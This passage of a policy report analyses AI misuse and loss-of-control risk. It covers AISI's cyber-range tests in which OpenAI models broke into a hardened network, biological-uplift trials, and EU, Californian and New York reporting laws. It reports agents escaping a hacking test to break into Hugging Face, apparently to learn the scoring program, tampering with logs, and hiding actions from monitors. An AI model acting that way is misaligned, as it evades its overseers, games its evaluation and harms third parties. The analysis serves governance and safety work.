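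Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with an American security firm, SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network's corporate, management and research parts are separate, and the designers did not plant a route between them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started on a machine connected to the network, with no password for it, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password.

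Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to challenge models for much longer.

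The models had to do their own research to get in, forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. It also differs greatly from GTG-1002, where the operators relied on standard tools and had to check whether Claude had invented its results.

AISI listed several reasons not to assume that the same attack would work on a real company:

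- It had switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter ones, and that customers need extra vetting for wider access to cyber functions.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

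The router mistake matters most because it removed a stage of the attack that the designers meant to be difficult. However, AISI thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He did not consider the result proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

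AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on misuse. The models might only save time for a skilled state team that could have solved Zero Energy anyway, but they might give a criminal with little training a good chance where there was none before. The test is consistent with both, though $168 is clearly within a criminal's budget.

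OpenAI has designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its own safety framework. The designation is a judgement about capability and does not mean that anyone has used the model to cause a disaster. It is somewhat credible because a developer has commercial reasons to avoid a label that obliges it to restrict its product.

### Why limits on access buy only months

Expert Insights, citing AISI, reports that the length of cyber operation the best models can reliably carry out alone has doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, the best models would go from managing one hour of an expert's work to about five hours in a year. The trend may not continue, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy does not suggest that it has slowed.

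AISI also estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. OpenAI can refuse a customer in another country, and the United States can tell it to, but neither can stop that customer from downloading a similarly capable open-weight model from a third country once one exists. If the gap were six months, an ability that OpenAI restricted in December would be available without restrictions the following June.

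Some abilities may spread later than the estimate suggests, because a developer could decide not to publish its model or the gap could widen. Large models also need expensive hardware, although an attacker can rent it. But a government that restricts access to its own country's models should expect to delay misuse rather than prevent it, and should plan what to do in the meantime.

The plan is mostly repair work. Haigh wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect anything that does not need the internet, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. He admits that none of this advice is new. Frontier models can help, since officials have used them to find flaws in government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to find. A few months is plenty of time for a company that can repair its network in a week, but a hospital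 that runs on twenty-year-old machines would need much longer.

### Biological weapons

Almost all the evidence about biological weapons comes from tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These safeguards were a precaution and do not show that the models had given anyone such help.

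A model can pass a written biology test and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Laboratory work depends on practical skills that people usually learn from each other, such as recognising when a cell culture has gone wrong. To measure how much a model helps, researchers therefore have to watch people try the work.

One randomised trial compared 153 novices working in a laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. This result is mildly reassuring, and it is better evidence about marginal risk than any of the cyber findings because it includes a comparison with people who had no AI.

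A trial of this size can detect only a large effect, so the result does not show that AI made no difference. Suppose the researchers split the participants evenly and 10 per cent succeeded without AI. AI would then have to raise the success rate to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The trial could easily miss a smaller increase, and even a small one would matter if many people were trying to make a pathogen.

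The result is also old for this field. In AISI's cyber tests, one generation of OpenAI models failed every time and the next always succeeded. Progress in biology may be slower, because an AI model still cannot physically do the lab work. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the reassuring result applies only to older models than those a would-be poisoner can now use.

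Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a way to think about the remaining danger. They use a standard model of the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that AI help with planning will probably increase the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, because more people will know enough to try and their plans will be better. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because physical obstacles remain. If AI raised both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, expected harm would rise to 2.25 times its previous level with no change in severity.

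That example is only arithmetic. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the direction of each change but not its size, and they assume in their argument that terrorists can get capable models, perhaps as open weights. They are less certain about biological attacks than about terrorism in general, and think the effect on biological attacks could be significantly higher than they assess.

Kempkey and colleagues find, from evidence on drug cartels, that dangerous human skills have spread across borders so far, rather than knowledge about AI. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. In 2025, Ukrainian investigators were looking into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the rise in attacks had begun before those reports. If a biological weapon requires the same kind of hands-on learning, a chatbot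 removes only some of the difficulty.

### Whether any case was catastrophic

None of the recorded cases came close to what Britain's National Risk Register scores as catastrophic. GTG-1002 got into a handful of organisations. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left people unable to use benefit websites for days, but the department kept paying benefits. Losses from espionage are hard to measure, and GTG-1002's victims may have lost more than anyone has disclosed, but there is no sign of catastrophic losses.

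The best-documented harms are smaller and more common than the catastrophic harm governments warned of at Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues describe people using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. They consider it well established that these harms occur, though there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Such crimes can ruin a victim's life, and many probably cross borders.

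Claims about catastrophic misuse therefore rest on forecasts and on evidence of what AI can do. That evidence is now strong for cyberattacks, where a model already on sale has broken into a hardened network in tests. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where the only laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is limited reassurance about cyberattacks, because almost all of that time passed with models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released only two weeks before AISI published its results. Waiting for observed harm would also be a poor policy for pathogens, because the first clear case might be an epidemic. Governments could learn more, at much less risk, by repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more people.

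## Which laws have turned the two risks into duties?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI to address both loss of control and misuse. These laws mainly require companies to assess risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents, and companies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. Most other governments that researchers have studied have written about AI but have not imposed binding duties on the companies that build the models.

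### How the Bletchley wording entered European law

EU legislators finished the Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024, the year after the Bletchley Declaration. In recital 110, part of the preamble, they noted that "international approaches" had drawn attention to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which repeats the declaration's wording exactly. They also listed dangers from the G7's Hiroshima code, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves.

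Governments used the sentence at Bletchley to explain why they wanted to study frontier AI. It now appears in a recital of the Act, where it helps explain "systemic risk", a legal term that triggers duties. A recital imposes no duties itself, but courts can use it to interpret the rest of a law.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 mentions neither misuse nor loss of control, so a developer has to look elsewhere to find out which risks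 to assess.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The main source of these duties is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code splits misuse into particular dangers but keeps loss of control as one category. Manipulation could fall under either risk, since a propagandist might use a model to deceive voters, or a model might deceive its own operators.

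Under the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. This is much broader than the strict definition by Bengio and colleagues. Because of the word "or", losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so engineers who can switch a model off but can no longer train it to drop a harmful goal have lost control of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that the loss does not have to be irreversible.

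A broad definition suits a law meant to prevent harm, because a developer has to act while it can still fix the problem. It suits incident statistics less well, because if one company reports every model that ignores a stop command for a minute and another reports only escapes, nobody can compare their totals.

A signatory first writes a framework for managing these risks. It then identifies the risks of a particular model, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards. CSET explains that the signatory must repeat this process until every risk is acceptable. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the signatory reports its findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, before putting the model on the market.

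Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes hides its actions from a monitor. The developer might add a second monitor and test again. If the model evades that one too, the developer cannot just publish the result and release the model anyway. Schwab and colleagues describe this part of the Code as an obligation "not to proceed". The Seoul commitments contained a similar promise, but under the Code a public authority receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

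The company still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits this freedom. Signatories are expected to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with simpler methods. For example, they cannot rely on last year's test for deception if researchers have since shown that models can recognise it as a test.

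The Code contains the most detailed European rules on loss of control, but they apply only to companies that choose to sign it. The experts who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. In 2026, legislators removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid across the EU. Signing does not prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues explain that a company may rely on the Code to show that it complies, but that only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

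### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

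The Commission's powers cover breaches of the Act, so it cannot fine a company merely for ignoring a code it never signed. It would have to show that the company had failed to test its model properly or reduce the model's risks. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Withdrawal is the Commission's strongest power, but like the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call, it cannot stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model or an agent that has already escaped.

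The Commission also needs people who can tell whether a developer's tests are sound. Schwab and colleagues report that it has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control. They also cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its job, so companies may lead the Code's implementation.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets a numerical threshold for "catastrophic", which no declaration does. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

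The legislature explained that it was concerned about both "malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

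- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is far below the 1,000 deaths that Britain's risk register has associated with its catastrophic score. Either threshold is enough by itself, so an attack that injured nobody but caused $1.1 billion in damage would qualify.

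The definition covers only some cyberattacks that misuse AI. If a hacker tells an agent to attack a power grid and then leaves it alone, the attack falls under the second item. If he approves each important step, he may be providing meaningful oversight, and then the attack fits none of the three descriptions. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved several stages of their operation, so a similar attack that caused $2 billion in damage might not count. This is odd, because a skilled person guiding an agent may well do more damage than the agent alone.

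The legislature also wrote marginal risk into the law. Information from a model does not count if a person could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's advice on pathogens by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same advice.

### What California requires

California's law places duties on "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California.

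California law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. This makes part of the Seoul commitments legally binding, because a company that violates its own framework now faces civil penalties. The company still writes the framework and, as under the Seoul commitments, may change it, but it must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

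Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This duty gives Californian officials some warning of powerful in-house models, which British officials have worried about discovering too late.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents". The signatories of the Paris Call left "AI control incident" undefined, whereas California lists four kinds:

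- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind requires no victims, so it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, every laboratory that tested its models for deception would have to report any deception it found.

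California's legislature did not define "loss of control". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 defines it broadly, including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", as quoted by Stix and colleagues. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200. A Californian court would probably require something more serious, but a company deciding whether to file a report has little guidance.

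### New York's shorter deadline

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to be closer to California's law. The amended definitions largely follow SB 53. The biggest difference for developers is that New York requires them to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The act's duties start on 1 January 2027.

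### One incident under three laws

In a hypothetical case, a Californian company is testing an agent built on a frontier model that it already sells in Europe. The agent leaves its test environment and disables the network of a group of hospitals in Brazil. Staff need nine hours to stop it. Twelve patients suffer serious injuries, and the damage comes to $300 million.

| Question | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
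|---|---|---|---|
| Is it catastrophic? | no, because both figures are too low | no, on the definition it shares with California | the Act has no such category, but this is probably a "serious incident" |
| Must the company report it? | yes, as a loss of control that caused injury | yes, on the same basis | probably |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | the state's authorities | AI Office |
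| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are still in danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay"; within days for signatories of the Code |
| Does harm abroad count? | yes, since the definitions have no geographic limit | probably | probably, though the Act focuses on risks to the EU |

In California, the company would have to report the incident because twelve people were injured. If the agent had caused the same $300 million in damage without hurting anyone, the company would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived its developers in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody reported injuries, but the agents tried to tamper with logs, and a lawyer would have to decide whether this was deception of the required kind.

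If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, as this one would while the hospitals were offline, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A Brazilian agency would be the sensible choice for hospitals in Brazil, but the law does not specify this or provide for California to pass the report on to Brazil. Officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. Harm to the Brazilian hospitals would therefore count towards the company's duty to report, but Brazil might have to learn the cause from the company or the news.

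The European deadline depends on the kind of harm. BCLP reports that the Code gives signatories two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. If technicians restored the hospitals' network by the next morning, the company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that the five-day deadline applied.

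A bigger problem would arise if the company had not yet released the model. The EU Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that it had no duty to report the incident in Europe, even if the hospitals were in Portugal. California's law has no such exemption and covers harm from a model's development as well as its use. The difference matters because the agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage during tests.

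Near misses can also go unreported. If engineers had stopped the agent just before it reached the hospitals, California would again require a report only if the agent had deceived them in the way described. The Code defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that the developer decides whether one is important enough to report. The developer also employs the engineers who know most about what nearly happened.

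### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

When Schwab and colleagues finished their survey on 30 July 2026, no Brazilian law required the company to tell Brazil about the attack. The country's only reporting duty in force covered generative AI in its courts, and a general AI bill had been before the legislature for more than three years.

The study examines twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that matter to how AI is used or regulated but host no frontier developer. They include the EU, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 such provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 cases in which a search found nothing.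 An AI model helped extract and code most of the records. Researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

To avoid missing the two risks, they allowed a document that did not define general-purpose AI to qualify if it contained a provision on loss of control or on AI help with CBRN weapons. Even so, they found only 11 risk-assessment provisions that named loss of control and 11 that named CBRN help, compared with 21 that named fundamental rights.

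Schwab and colleagues count provisions and do not say how many jurisdictions address either risk. Their examples show that at least four address loss of control (the EU, the United Arab Emirates, India, and Australia through the state of New South Wales) and at least three address AI help with CBRN weapons (the EU, Singapore and Taiwan). France and Germany are also subject to the EU's rules.

Few of these provisions bind developers. Singapore's is part of a voluntary testing framework, and Taiwan's calls on public authorities to classify risks. New South Wales asks its own agencies whether a system can be shut down without resisting. Only the EU and South Korea legally require developers across the economy to assess risks, and South Korea's law doesn't mention loss of control or CBRN weapons. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample was legally required to report a serious incident.

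Outright bans are rarer still. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, one concerned CBRN weapons and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control came from the Emirates, largely in ethics guidance. The wording also varies. Emirati texts say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while Indian guidelines call for a person to approve critical actions, so the same product could satisfy one rule and break the other.

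The researchers chose the sample for its range, so it does not represent the world. They also left out defence and national security laws, which are likely to contain some rules on weapons. They built their categories partly from the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best.

The low figure for CBRN weapons is less worrying than it looks, because using a chatbot to make a biological weapon is already illegal in most countries, though the law usually places no duty on the company whose chatbot helped. No such older law covers loss of control. If an AI agent disables a hospital and nobody told it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, and there may be no offence at all unless the law places a duty on the developer.

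## What do the two categories leave out?

The two categories cover cases such as a poisoner who consults a chatbot (misuse) and an agent that nobody can switch off (loss of control). The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category exactly. Critics also name dangers such as war, concentrated power and discrimination, which require neither a criminal nor a runaway system.

### One attack, three classifications

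In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This was not intentional misuse, because no person asked them to attack the company, and it was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because people stopped them. An official could still accurately call it a control failure, a cyberattack or a badly contained test, and would look for a different remedy in each case.

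If it was a control failure, the fault is in the model. OpenAI would need to find out whether its training rewarded this behaviour, change the training, and watch its agents more closely. This would be slow and uncertain, because nobody has a method that fully ensures a model acts as its developers intend.

If it was a cyberattack, the agents' motives hardly matter. OpenAI ran the agents, so courts and prosecutors should hold it responsible for the damage. A claim for compensation would be easier than a prosecution, because hacking offences usually require intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this.

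If it was a badly contained test, the remedy is engineering. Regulators could set standards for isolating agents and inspect the companies that test them, much as they inspect laboratories that handle pathogens. This is probably the quickest of these remedies, but it would not prevent harm from an agent that a customer deliberately connects to the internet to do its job.

A government can pursue all of these remedies at once. But officials who classify the attack as "loss of control" may fund alignment research and overlook the network settings.

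### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues tried to define loss of control more precisely in their Loss of Control Playbook, written before the attack. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost.

They judged each scenario by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly they suffer. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. They then distinguished three degrees.

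| Degree | Economic damage | How hard it is to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | below about $1.4 billion | easy, at little or no cost | an agent buys something when its user only wanted to know the cheapest price |
| Bounded loss of control | above that, but short of an existential catastrophe | difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | a system locks administrators out of infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
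| Strict loss of control | an existential catastrophe | impossible | humanity becomes extinct |

The "strict" degree of loss of control described by Stix and colleagues is far more extreme than the definition by Bengio and colleagues, under which regaining control may be possible but extremely costly. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation, the mildest degree. Stix and colleagues therefore inferred that deviations do not count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it.

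A high threshold keeps officials from raising the alarm whenever a chatbot disobeys an instruction. But the absence of small events from scenarios written to warn of disaster is weak evidence that the term should exclude them, because people writing such warnings naturally choose disasters.

The $1.4 billion figure is also somewhat arbitrary. It is the inflation-adjusted version of a threshold in a 2011 American risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so Stix and colleagues could have defended a boundary a tenth as high. An agent that evaded its developer's control and caused $1.1 billion in damage would meet California's threshold for catastrophe but would not count as a loss of control in the Playbook.

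A deeper problem is that the Playbook uses one estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. It treats the two as nearly equivalent for its 12 scenarios, but they can differ in other cases. If the booking agent from the earlier example kept copying itself and nobody could ever delete all the copies, it would be extremely persistent. But if it cost its victims only a few million dollars, the Playbook's threshold would classify it as a deviation, a category for events that are easy to stop.

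The Playbook's practical advice does not depend on these boundaries. Stix and colleagues think researchers do not yet know which capabilities or tendencies would cause a loss of control, so they advise officials to decide whether a setting is too dangerous for the system, whether the task requires each tool, and what minimum permissions the system needs. The agents in OpenAI's test, for example, needed hacking tools but not a route to another company's servers.

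These limits would help even if researchers solved alignment, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction. They should also help against some misuse, since a criminal who hijacks an agent with few permissions can do little with it.

### Losing control without any AI gaining it

The Playbook leaves out cases where people gradually lose influence over their own affairs, because Stix and colleagues considered them too uncertain to assess. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, put such cases at the centre. They object that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. (Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do.)

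On this definition, what matters is whether people can still get what they need, not whether they can command a machine. Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control, which a court can illustrate:

- It must be able to set goals and change them, such as reaching correct verdicts within a year.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Judges hear evidence, reach a verdict and have somebody enforce it.
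- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, such as a sudden rise in cases.
- Its parts must pursue compatible goals. Clerks whom the court rewards only for speed may undermine accuracy.

If litigants submitted so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges could not check it all, the court could no longer reach reliable verdicts. It would have lost control in this sense, even though each chatbot did what its user asked and no AI system gained control.

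The people who submitted the fakes were misusing AI, so this is both misuse and a loss of control. The official categories overlap in the same way, because misuse is a cause of harm and loss of control is a condition that people end up in. When an incident fits both, sorting it into one category means choosing between two correct answers.

Chin and colleagues apply the idea of loss of control widely. Their examples include police forces that rely on biased facial recognition, workers whose skills fade because AI does the task for them, and a Dutch system that wrongly flagged benefit claimants for fraud. They also point out that control is relative, since a company may fully control a product while its customers lose control of their lives.

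The definition is too broad for an incident channel or a criminal law. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and governments failed to reach their goals long before they had computers. If every such failure counted, a report of an AI system's escape would have to compete for attention with reports of bad hiring software. But the definition suits emergency planning. A health ministry could use it to ask whether its hospitals would still work if their AI systems failed for any reason.

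António Guterres has used "control" in a similarly broad sense. He warned in Bridgetown that humanity must keep control of its own world, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

### Armed forces and other state use

The declarations contain almost nothing about armed forces. The Bridgetown summit also left out military AI, according to Berliner Zeitung, although Guterres repeated his call there for a ban on autonomous weapons. He called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable", Noroeste reports.

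Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in American defence documents can mean that an adversary has taken over an autonomous or nuclear weapon. The definition by Bengio and colleagues excludes this case because the adversary controls the weapon.

Governments can reply that they discuss military AI elsewhere. Talks on autonomous weapons continue in Geneva, a series of summits deals with responsible military use, and the United States and China have talked to each other about human involvement in nuclear and other military decisions. Keeping military talks separate lets countries with secret weapons programmes sign texts on civilian AI that they might otherwise refuse.

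The reply would be stronger if the separate forums had achieved more. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the military summit in Spain in February 2026 signed its declaration, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The United States and China did not. The declaration sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but is not legally binding. About 60 countries had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries go ahead. Negotiators in Geneva have extended their talks only until 2028.

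Military and civilian technology are also hard to separate. In Geneva in July, Guterres warned that powerful AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, Johnson reports. An army can use the same model as a bank, but it will be much less willing to publish what went wrong when the model fails.

A government's use of AI within its own country is even harder to fit into the two categories. If a government uses facial recognition to track its opponents, it has not lost control of the system, and it will call the tracking policing rather than misuse. Misuse requires an intention to harm, and under the declarations, each government judges its own intentions.

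### Power in a few hands

An AI system can be under control and still be dangerous because of who controls it. Guterres has raised this danger more often than anyone else in these debates. At the New Delhi summit, he said that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India (2026). dpa-AFX reports that in Bridgetown he described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from governments to a small number of companies and people. He also warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon.

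Neither official category covers a model that perfectly obeys one billionaire, unless he uses it to do harm. That would be misuse. Until then, the model is not a case of loss of control either, because that term means a system operates outside *anyone's* control.

Some measures against the two risks could concentrate power further. The simplest way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is to let only a few trusted organisations use it. The developer or its government chooses those organisations, which then have an advantage over everyone else.

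One reply is that concentrated power is a matter for competition law, taxation and elections, which governments already have. Another is that spreading power has its own dangers. An open-weight model reduces dependence on a few companies, but anyone can remove its safeguards. Both replies are partly right, but a small country's competition authority can do little about a company whose laboratories are abroad, and many of the measures in the Paris Call depend on the cooperation of the companies whose power is in question.

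### Losing control of the companies

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the idea that people are losing control of a technology. He said of September's Call for Control that politicians overlook that they are losing control of the companies that make it, according to cash.ch. He expects a worldwide agreement to take years, while the companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He thinks the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

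This follows from a broader argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that powerful AI carries short-term and long-term risks but reject the extreme stories that it will save or destroy humanity. AlgorithmWatch criticises such stories for assuming that technology inevitably progresses. If progress is not inevitable, each step towards a dangerous system is somebody's decision. The term "loss of control" hides this because it describes something that happens to people without identifying who did it.

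Spielkamp is right that ordinary care would have prevented much of the harm in 2026, and companies take more care when carelessness is punished. But his proposal has limits. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, and the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, which is when the agents attacked. Executives who feared prison might also become less willing to report their own incidents. And a company that follows the law can still lose control of its model if nobody knows how to make it reliable.

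Spielkamp has also been more dismissive of the technical risk. In an undated statement by AlgorithmWatch, he listed the possibility of AI systems getting out of control among "extremely unrealistic risks" that distract people from present harms. That view is difficult to defend after the attacks of 2026. But the attacks strengthen his argument about responsibility, which does not depend on that view.

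### Everyday harms

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, repeats an old complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from well-documented harms and human rights violations, including discrimination and intrusive surveillance. Job loss is another harm, and Chin and colleagues mention employers who cut staff on the false assumption that AI can replace them.

The best reply is that governments already regulate many of these harms. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that nearly twice as many risk-assessment provisions named fundamental rights as named loss of control. Countries also disagree deeply about surveillance, so an international text on it would probably contain little of substance.

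But everyday harms may not be separate from catastrophic ones. Passive loss of control would begin with officials who defer to a system because it is cheap and usually right. If a benefits office cannot notice and correct a biased system, there is little reason to expect a finance ministry to do so with a far more capable one. AlgoSoc's piece makes the related point that companies try to make the model itself more reliable, although the history of safety engineering shows that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. That is an overstatement, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the underlying point, since the agents' surroundings failed along with the agents.

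### Unequal means

The focus on frontier AI also leaves out older and weaker models. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that risks can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions. A clinic may harm its patients by using an outdated model in a language the model handles badly.

Guterres said in Bridgetown that many countries lack the expertise to assess such systems or protect their citizens from them, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Mia Mottley warned there that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions. She wanted immediate investment in local infrastructure, data and training.

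Governments did address access in New Delhi, as defenders of the short list can point out. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that their declaration refers to a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources more widely. But the declaration mentions neither misuse nor loss of control, so it treats access as an alternative to safety. For a poor country the two are closely connected, because faster access without people who can test the systems would expose it to more of both risks.

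### Wars between smaller powers

The declarations deal mainly with models and the people who build or use them, and hardly with the circumstances of use. War is the most important of these. Kempkey and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on war between great powers and neglected civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

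They think smaller wars could make great-power war more likely, and describe the risk as a product of four factors:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that governments defuse)

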